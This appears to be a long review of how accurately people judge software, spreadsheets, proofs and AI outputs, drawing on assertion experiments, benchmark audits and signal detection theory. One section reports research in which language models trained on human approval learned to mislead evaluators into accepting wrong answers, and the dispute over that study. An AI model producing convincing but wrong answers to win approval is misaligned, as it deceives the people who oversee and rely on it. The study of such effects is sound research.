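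Baral and Offutt, in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, separated these skills for automated tests. They collected tests that people had written for programs with known faults, then copied each test and replaced its check with one that compares everything the program prints. If the copy failed and the original passed, the output had contained a failure that the original check missed.

A test is called blind if it passes because it doesn't check the part of the output that is wrong. For example, if a program misspells a name as "Anita Borgg", a test that compares only the first name passes, because "Anita" is correct.

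| Who wrote the tests | Program | Failures in the output | Failures the test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and professionals (earlier study) | Various | 93 | 28 (30%) |
| Students | Quiz scheduler | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| Students | Calendar | 163 | 47 (29%) |
| Professionals | Quiz scheduler | 14 | 13 (93%) |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 39% to 95% because Baral and Offutt calculated a rate for each fault and then averaged the rates. The table uses the totals instead.

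The calendar result looks better than it should because 63 of the 163 failures were crashes, which are easy to detect. One of the five faults caused all 63 by stopping the program with an error when somebody entered an impossible month, and the tests reported every one. The other four faults produced a wrong but normal-looking calendar, and the tests missed 47 of those 100 failures.

The professionals' result is startling but rests on very little data. Five small teams wrote 14 tests, and each fault showed up in only two to four of them, so a few badly written tests could explain the whole figure. In the earlier study, full-time testers also did worse than undergraduates, missing 9 of 17 failures, while the undergraduates missed 4 of 30. Baral and Offutt speculate that students now learn test automation properly in courses while professionals pick it up at work.

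Some blind tests checked the relevant output but expected the wrong value. One fault gave August 30 days, and some authors checked the whole month but had copied the expected 30 days from the program's output. Test generators also copy expected values from the program. Other authors misunderstood the requirements. The quiz scheduler was supposed to extend its booking period when a holiday week fell within it, so the correct end date in one test was 21 March. The author expected 14 March, which the faulty program also printed.

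Some people also didn't know how to capture printed text in a test, and one wrote no assertions at all, so the percentages include technical problems as well as failures of judgment. A person whose automated test didn't catch the missing day in the August calendar might have noticed it when reading the calendar on the screen.

### Searching for errors in spreadsheets and code

In the assertion experiments, the researchers showed participants each item and asked them to judge it. People who inspect a spreadsheet or code have to find the errors themselves, and can miss one by not examining the part that contains it.

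*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants looked for errors in spreadsheets. They found 60% of the errors on average. Panko says a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in software, which is why companies that inspect code formally use teams.

The averages depend heavily on which errors the material contains. Panko cites a 2004 experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest ones. Nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to detect because a formula that leaves out a cost can look sensible, and the inspector has to think of what isn't there. Proofreading shows a similar but smaller difference, with people catching about 81% of simple spelling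 errors and 66% of more complex ones.

Experience seems to improve speed more than accuracy. In a 1993 experiment that Panko describes, people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspection sooner but did not find more errors than the others.

### Misses and false alarms by study

| Study | Participants and task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staats and colleagues | 30 students, Daikon's invariants | 26–59% | 9–32% |
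| Jahangirova and colleagues | 33 students and 6 professionals, assertions | 54%, plus 26% "don't know" | 19% |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers, assertions from language models | 51% | 26% |
| Baral and Offutt | Students and professionals, writing automated tests | 29–93% | Not given |
| Panko, spreadsheets | Over 1,000 people in nine experiments | 40% | Not given |
| Panko, code | Single inspectors in several experiments | 60–80% | Not given |

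The first three rows are the closest to verdicts in the strict sense, and their results agree fairly well given how different the tasks were. The other rows lack false alarm figures, so they don't show whether the spreadsheet inspectors were better than the programmers at telling correct from incorrect or just quicker to call things wrong.

Many of the participants were students, but it isn't clear that professionals would have done much better. The six professionals in the experiment by Jahangirova and colleagues did clearly better than the students, and industrial experience was the only background factor associated with better answers. In the much larger group that Kaufman and Murali tested, neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. The professionals who wrote tests for Baral and Offutt did worse than the students. Experience probably helps somewhat, and professionals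 probably still miss many errors, but a large experiment with professionals judging realistic work could change this estimate.

The programs were also tiny. HumanEval functions are a few lines long, and the Java classes had at most about 150 statements. Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on larger programs, which is plausible because a reader has more to keep in mind. But developers at work often know their program well and can run it, while the students who sorted Daikon's invariants had 20 to 25 minutes to learn unfamiliar code on paper. The engineers at Meta answered questions about their own changes, but none of the three assertion experiments had people judge code they had written.

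## How reliable are people as judges of AI outputs?

Two experts judging the same piece of AI-written work agree about 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of work. How often they are right is harder to measure because many AI outputs have no answer key. Experts wrote one for a well-known AI test, but later reviewers found many of its answers wrong. In one experiment with known answers, people working under time pressure accepted between 30% and 70% of the wrong outputs.

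### What is different about AI outputs

A tester who checks the shop's discount can compare it with the offer. But someone who asks a language model for a market report usually types only a few sentences, which leave out most of what separates a good report from a bad one. Judges have to fill in the rest from experience, and they may do so differently.

The answers are also long and fluent. In a person's work, a mistake often comes with other signs of trouble, such as a clumsy sentence or a missing step, but a model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. Reviewers also have far more answers to check, as happened at the software company whose pull requests tripled.

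Training can make a language model's errors depend on what its human judges overlook, which doesn't happen with ordinary software. Developers often collect people's verdicts on a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people approve of, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the judges overlook some kind of error, the training does nothing to remove it, and may encourage it if the error makes an answer look better.

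### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers often report how frequently two judges give the same verdict, because they can measure this without knowing the right answer. If two people disagree about whether a proof is valid, one of them must be wrong, but two people who agree may both be wrong. For example, 90% of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion about `common` accepted it. Two of them picked at random would have agreed about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), almost always on the wrong verdict.

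Disagreement isn't always a sign of error either. Two accountants can prefer different versions of the same spreadsheet without either of them being mistaken.

### Experts comparing professional work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, each based on a real piece of professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals and AI models do the tasks. Other experts from the same occupation then received the request, the background files and two or more unlabelled results, which they ranked.

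The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took the grader more than an hour. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, grading one model takes about a year of full-time work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the tasks but had a language model do the grading, probably to avoid this work.

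The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two people choosing a winner at random would agree half the time, or less if they could also call a tie, so the experts were responding to something in the work. But 71% is not very high for people who had spent an hour on the question.

The experts probably disagree partly because they value different things. They considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals, did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy, such as correct calculations. An expert who cares most about layout could therefore rank the same two documents differently from one who cares most about the figures, and the data doesn't show which of them is right. Readers also can't tell from the 71% how often two experts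 preferred the same document because both had overlooked a wrong number in it.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which results came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Strong feelings about AI could therefore have affected an expert's ranking.

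### Maintainers reviewing code that had passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source software. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), which counts as a success if it passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared this automatic oracle with a human one.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub much as they would at work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. The tests had missed real faults in some of these patches, which didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly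 written or ignored the project's conventions, so the share of faulty patches was smaller than half. Failing the tests was a more dependable sign than passing them. The maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems.

To see how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%.

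The other 32% may not be false alarms, because the only evidence that these patches were good is that an earlier reviewer had approved them. The 68% therefore measures agreement between two reviews of the same code. The reviews could differ because a project's standards had changed, or because METR's maintainers had to work without the automatic checks they normally use. On average, the maintainers rated the merged patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were over details.

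METR adjusted its results by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR reported 50%. This adjustment accounts for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept.

The patches came from models released in 2024 and 2025, which had one attempt and could not respond to comments, so the results are weak evidence of what current coding agents can do. The maintainers' inconsistency is still relevant. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, added the benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 to its overall index. FrontierCode 2.0 grades a change by whether a maintainer would merge it, so if maintainers often disagree, its grades depend partly on whose standards it follows.

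### Mathematicians grading proofs

Taste matters less in judging proofs, because a proof is either valid or not, but graders still have to decide how many skipped steps to tolerate. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs a reader.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave a reason. They were given the official solution where one existed, and after the first few hundred proofs they could also see a model-generated list of possible gaps. The project took four weeks, and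 each judge averaged about 15 verdicts a day. At that rate, a judge working eight hours a day would have had about half an hour for each proof.

Two judges graded the same proof in about a tenth of cases, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and one judge's mistakes have no connection with the other's. The two agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

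(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

which gives a *p* of about 0.05, or one wrong verdict in 20. The same formula would turn the 71% agreement in GDPval into an error rate of 18%, but that number would mean nothing, because GDPval has no right answers to be wrong about.

Even for proofs, the estimate depends on the assumption that the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose two judges grade 100 proofs and each makes five mistakes that the other doesn't. They disagree on ten proofs, and the formula correctly gives an error rate of about 5%. If both judges also accept five other invalid proofs whose flaws are hard to see, they still disagree on ten and the formula still gives about 5%, but each judge's actual error rate is now 10%.

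Both judges probably missed the same error in some cases, since most of the disagreements that the project's coordinator looked into involved an error that one judge had overlooked. Judges could also decline to grade a proof that they found too convoluted, which kept some of the hardest cases out of the figures. So 5% is better read as a lower limit.

If most of the judges' mistakes were misses, they must have missed more than 5% of the invalid proofs. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct, which leaves 57 invalid proofs in every 100. Missing five of those 57 would be a miss rate of about 9%.

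That is still far better than the programmers in the assertion experiments, who missed about half. The judges were strong mathematicians who had official solutions for many of the problems and detailed instructions the team had refined on about 300 trial proofs. They also had to justify every verdict in writing. Someone who reads a model's proof of a new theorem has no official solution to compare it with, and may well do worse.

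### Answer keys written by experts

The judges so far all looked at finished work, but experts can also make mistakes when they write the answers beforehand, as the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows. It has 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Its creators, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that each question received one to three reviews from people with a graduate degree in the field. Organizers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its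 accuracy in full.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, became suspicious of some of the questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It had experts compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research (described in the online post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). HLE's creators responded with their own check. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed the whole benchmark, while *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined the physics questions.

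| Who checked | Which questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | 29% of answers conflict with published research |
| HLE's creators | A health-related subset | 18% wrong, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 undecided |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 in physics, text only | At least 86 defective (43%) |
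| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics that need several steps of reasoning | 16 answers wrong or physically impossible (16%) |

The percentages vary so much partly because the reviewers counted different things. Zhai and colleagues' repairs could be as small as a correction to the notation, so their result doesn't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Ansari and colleagues counted a question as defective if it left out an assumption needed to settle the answer, even if the official answer was right under one reading. But they examined only the 98 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any defective question on which the model matched the official answer even once.

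Some of the mistakes were simple. One question concerns the angles at which an observer sees four stars, and asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The official answer was −√2, but the ratio can't be negative, because a cosine is never greater than 1. The question's writer had derived the right formula and then made a mistake in the final arithmetic. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A reviewer could have caught the mistake without solving the problem, by checking whether the answer could be negative, but the question passed review.

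These figures still exaggerate how often experts get their own questions wrong, because HLE's creators selected questions that AI could not answer. They tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. A question with a wrong official answer is very likely to pass, because a model that solves it correctly will appear to have failed.

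Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and give a wrong answer to 50 of them (5%). If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and those are removed, 190 sound questions remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The final set has about 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong answer, up from 5%. Prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions may have increased the share of faulty ones by rewarding people for any question the models failed. FutureHouse also blamed the incentives behind the benchmark.

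Selecting questions that the models had failed made the share of wrong answers high before the reviewers saw them, but that doesn't excuse the reviewers for approving many of those answers. A few minutes per question was evidently not enough to check them.

The people who audited HLE could be wrong too. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, physics PhD students reviewed answers that four benchmarks, including HLE, had marked as wrong, and labeled each as the fault of the question or its official answer, the automatic grader, or the model. There were 196 instances in which two students reviewed the same case, and they chose the same label in 140 of them (71%).

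The students agreed no more often than the GDPval graders, but in 34 of their 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, or 11% of the total, close to the rate at which the judges of competition proofs disagreed. Both students had also read a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have nudged them towards the same label. A third review settled every disagreement.

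Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions undecided, more than a quarter of the benchmark, even after using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final review by their own specialists. The team lacked the expertise to settle some of these questions, and the experts continued to disagree on others. Nobody can currently say whether a person judging a model's answer to one of these questions is right or wrong.

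In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It should contain fewer errors, but refinement alone doesn't guarantee that. The later audits found many mistakes in the original HLE even after its creators had invited the public to report them.

### Judging a model trained on human approval

In an older experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether people make more mistakes when judging small language models' answers after the models have learned from human approval than before. Unlike in most of the studies above, the correct answers were known in advance.

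In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a long text, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the freelancers could check only parts of them. Earlier readers with no time limit had established the right answers. All the freelancers were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

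In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a given problem. They could write tests and run the program. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output. Wen and colleagues calculated the second rate using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

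| Task | All wrong verdicts: before / after | Misses: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, model trained on general user preferences | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

After the model was trained, the freelancers in the first reading set-up were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. They worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes both times. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

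Wen and colleagues used automatic stand-ins for human approval during training. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a trial had mostly written simple tests. How well the stand-ins were set up has since become the main point of dispute.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the training code cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The program that scored the model's arguments wasn't given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Wen replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that those judges had other help,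 and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

They then repeated the training for the set-up based on general user preferences, with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had barely changed in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the other two set-ups. They found that the training for programming had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

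This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading models. It weakens the measurements of the evaluators much less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment or dispute its figures. However odd the training was, people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues also agree that rewarding approval can in principle encourage misleading answers, and say that this has already happened in released products whose developers trained them on users' feedback.

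The experiment doesn't show how often people misjudge the outputs of today's models, which are much more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues used. A better model gives fewer wrong answers, but those that remain could be easier or harder to spot. The corrected training run didn't settle this, because no people judged its outputs. Wen and colleagues did find that when they rewarded models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, people accepted the models' wrong answers far less often. If that holds more widely, the danger is greatest in work such as reports and advice, where developers can't check correctness automatically and must rely on human verdicts for training as well.

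## Why do careful people miss errors?

People who judge software miss errors mainly because wrong and right items look much alike to them. Their tendency to accept what they see matters less than one might expect. Errors are harder to spot when they fit the wording of a description or when nobody has written down what is correct. Experiments on visual search suggest that people also miss more errors when errors are rare. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicts who will judge correctly.

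### Separating ability from caution

Two judges can each miss half of the errors for different reasons. One sees nothing wrong, while the other notices something odd but reports an error only when almost certain. Psychologists distinguish these reasons with signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses that include lie detection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection.

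The theory assumes that each output gives the judge some impression of wrongness, and that the judge says "incorrect" when this impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion. Incorrect outputs seem more wrong on average, but some of them look fine and some correct outputs look suspicious. The strengths of these impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for incorrect ones.

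The measure *d′* ("d prime") is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. A judge with a *d′* of 0 can't tell the outputs apart at all. The measure *c* is the distance from the criterion to the point midway between the peaks. A judge with a positive *c* leans towards "correct", and one with a negative *c* leans towards "incorrect". The formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

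where *H* is the judge's sensitivity (the share of errors caught) and *F* is the false alarm rate. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Confusingly, many psychologists use the word "sensitivity" for *d′* instead.

In Kaufman and Murali's study, programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones. Since *z*(0.49) is −0.025 and *z*(0.26) is −0.643, *d′* is about 0.62, which means they had some ability to tell right from wrong, and *c* is about 0.33, which means they leaned towards answering "correct".

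With the same *d′* and no lean toward either answer, they would have caught 62% of the wrong assertions but rejected 38% of the right ones, and their overall accuracy would have barely changed. To catch 90% of the wrong assertions, they would have had to reject about 75% of the right ones. Telling these programmers to be more suspicious would mostly replace misses with false alarms. Real improvement requires a higher *d′*, which means making errors easier to see.

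People lean toward accepting output as correct even when it doesn't come from AI. The students who sorted Daikon's invariants for Staats and colleagues were judging the output of an ordinary program, and they showed this bias. For the six groups of students, the formulas give a *c* between 0.03 and 0.60 and a *d′* between about 0.4 and 1.5. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may trust suggestions from AI too readily, which may add to the bias.

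### What the pooled figures hide

Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's verdicts only when they have similar ability and similar criteria. Otherwise, pooling can make a group look worse than any of its members. Suppose two judges each have a *d′* of 2. One is suspicious and catches 98% of the errors with 50% false alarms, while the other is cautious and catches 50% with 2% false alarms. Their pooled verdicts catch 74% with 26% false alarms, which gives a *d′* of only 1.3.

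Kaufman and Murali's participants each judged only ten assertions, about half of them wrong, which is too few to calculate a useful *d′* for each person. Someone who caught every wrong assertion would have an *H* of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. The formulas also assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no verdicts, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful.

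Pooling different items hides even more. The table shows the formulas' results for the five functions that Kaufman and Murali chose for their think-aloud study, calculated from the verdicts in the main experiment.

| Function | Rejected the wrong assertion | Rejected the right assertion | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
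| `common` | 10% | 8% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

For the last three functions, people could hardly tell the right assertion from the wrong one. They accepted both assertions about `common` but rejected both about `match_parens`, which a general habit of accepting things can't explain. Few people judged these extreme cases, so the exact values mean little. Still, how believable an item looks seems to matter at least as much as the judge's usual caution.

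### Errors that fit the description

An error can look believable because it matches the wording of the description the judge is checking against. The function `has_close_elements` reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and Murali discuss an assertion that whenever the function returns true, the list contains two numbers `i` and `j` that are closer than the threshold, with `i != j`. The condition `i != j` seems to match "any two numbers", but it compares values rather than positions, so the assertion rejects a correct result when the only close numbers are duplicates.

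In the assertion, `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. The condition `i != j` therefore makes the assertion ignore two equal numbers in different positions, although it seems only to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself. For the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly returns true and the assertion fails. Anyone who tries a list with a repeated number will find the mistake. Someone who compares the assertion with the description will see "two numbers" in the description and two unequal numbers in the assertion, but may well not realize that the difference matters.

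Such a comparison often works, though, and the think-aloud participants used it most consistently on the assertions that people in the main experiment had found easy. In that experiment, the odds of a correct verdict were about twice as high for assertions that checked a value's type or stated an arithmetic equality, which are easy to match with a description, and about 30% lower for "if this, then that" statements. Kaufman and Murali looked at many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

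Staats and colleagues found something similar in the wrong invariants that more than 80% of their students had judged correct. These usually described what a sensible reader would expect, and failed only in an unusual case. For example, the constructor of the matrix class stores the table of numbers it receives, and Daikon reported that the stored table equals the one received. This looks trivially true because they are the same object, but it fails if somebody creates a matrix from `null`, since Daikon's comparison function returns false when both tables are `null`. The students had the definition of that function on paper, but few seem to have connected it with this case.

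Some people may not recalculate because they don't think they need to. *How do students test software units?* (2021) asked students whether they were satisfied if the output of a complicated calculation looked reasonable, without redoing it by hand. Only one of about 30 agreed. In an earlier study by Kolikant, 33% of high school students and 69% of college students agreed with a similar statement. Such surveys measure what students consider acceptable, and students who know they should recalculate may still not do it.

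### Nothing clear to judge against

A judge also needs to know what counts as correct. If a shop promises 10% off "large orders", nobody can say whether a €100 order should get the discount. In signal detection terms, an unclear requirement lowers *d′*, and changing the criterion doesn't help.

The assertion experiments mostly avoided this problem because participants could treat the program as correct. Kaufman and Murali also removed three functions because the originals were ambiguous. The error rates in these experiments therefore come from unusually favourable conditions, and testers with vague requirements probably do worse. The online workers in *CrowdOracles* struggled when documentation was poor. The physics students who audited benchmark questions often disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault.

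### Rare errors

In most of the experiments on judging software, between a sixth and a half of the items were wrong, but errors in finished products are often much rarer. The evidence that rarity itself causes misses comes from visual search, where people look for an object in a picture.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures somewhat like X-rays of airport baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers thought that after many pictures with no target, people gave up searching sooner.

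In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, fruit and other objects. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows how many tools each group missed.

| Pictures with a tool | Misses, no corrections allowed | Misses, corrections allowed |
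|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so they had noticed many of their own mistakes without being told. People in the other group also slowed down after a miss, as if they knew they had made one.

Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves is too strong. Misses in the second group still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

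False alarms were below 1% throughout. For the group that couldn't make corrections, the formulas give a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three frequencies, while *c* rises from 0.6 to 1.4. These values are rough because they depend on a handful of false alarms, but they suggest that people remained equally able to tell a tool from a toy and became much more inclined to answer "no tool".

Later experiments show that slips of the hand can't be the whole explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing misses. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, although it should have prevented hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have just waited before starting to search. The only method that worked was to mix in bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether their answers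 were right. This also increased false alarms, as expected if it changed people's criterion for reporting a target.

In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target in the same session and missed the rarer kind more often. Tiredness, hasty key presses and giving up early should have affected both kinds equally, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* likewise attributes missed rare targets in moving displays to how much evidence people need before they respond to an item, rather than to how soon they stop looking.

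People can miss most of the rarest targets. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Players had also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the difference.

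How precisely people know what they are looking for also matters. In one experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. A tester who checks for a known bug while watching for "anything else wrong" has a similar task.

### Does the rarity effect apply to software?

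None of the assertion experiments varied how common errors were, so the rarity effect may not apply to software. People searching pictures in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per picture, while Kaufman and Murali's programmers took about two minutes per assertion. Few programmers are likely to press the wrong key after thinking for two minutes. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain the misses of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

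Programmers also make a different kind of mistake from people doing visual searches. Someone searching for a tool will almost always recognise it after looking directly at it, but programmers can look directly at a wrong assertion and still believe it is right, which is why their *d′* is 0.6 instead of 3.7. Misses in simple visual searches also seem to be mostly random. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier work in which missing a target once usually didn't make a person more likely to miss it again in the same picture. In software, however, there are some assertions that nearly everybody misjudges.

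The evidence from professionals is mixed even within visual inspection. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study in which rarity had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites other work showing that rarity does affect the accuracy of both radiologists and airport security officers.

The change in criterion is the part most likely to apply to software, because leaning towards "correct" makes sense when errors are rare. Suppose a judge knows that 10% of outputs are incorrect and wants to be right as often as possible. Before the judge looks at an output, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is correct. The judge should therefore say "incorrect" only if an incorrect output is at least nine times as likely as a correct one to look the way this one does. With a *d′* of 0.62, fewer than one in 1,000 incorrect outputs would look that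 bad, so the judge's best strategy is to approve practically everything.

Testers shouldn't follow this strategy, because a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. But anyone who learns from experience that most outputs are fine will be somewhat inclined to follow it. The assertion experiments therefore probably underestimate how often people miss errors in work where errors are rare.

### Long sessions

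People also tend to miss more errors the longer they check. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours, looking for an occasional double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items later in a shift.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the decline among inspectors usually comes from a change in criterion, rather than from tired people seeing less. Inspectors continue to notice faults about as well as before but become less willing to report them. The cause matters because a measure that changes inspectors' willingness to report faults won't help if they have stopped seeing them.

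The evidence from software is thin. In a small pilot study, Kaufman and Murali found that participants began to lose attention after ten assertions, so they set the limit at ten. The students in the Daikon experiment judged 84 to 127 invariants in one sitting, but Staats and colleagues did not report whether the students made more mistakes towards the end.

Mackworth's observers could miss a signal by looking away for a second, but people reviewing code can take a break because the code stays on the screen. The decline over time probably applies better to someone who has to approve hundreds of similar outputs in a day than to someone who reviews a few difficult changes.

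### Experience, confidence and complexity

Years of experience have proved a poor guide to choosing people who will give reliable verdicts. Kaufman and Murali also checked how much experience participants had writing assertions and how much they used language models, and neither predicted accuracy.

Some people are still better judges than others. In ten of twelve comparisons, Staats and colleagues found that students who got the hardest invariants right also did well overall, with correlations between 0.32 and 1.0. Guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, so the students differed in an ability that grades and years of experience didn't reflect. A short test with known answers might identify good judges better than a CV. Most participants in these studies were fairly similar, so the results don't rule out a larger difference between, say, beginners and people who have maintained a program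 for ten years.

Confidence is no better as a guide to whether a judgment is correct. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and two studies of related tasks had similar results. This is surprising under signal detection theory, because an output that seems very wrong should be wrong more often than one that seems slightly wrong.

*STL* (2023) asked people to validate specifications written in formal logic. They were more confident when they were right, but by 0.09 standard deviations, which is too small a difference to be useful. Participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

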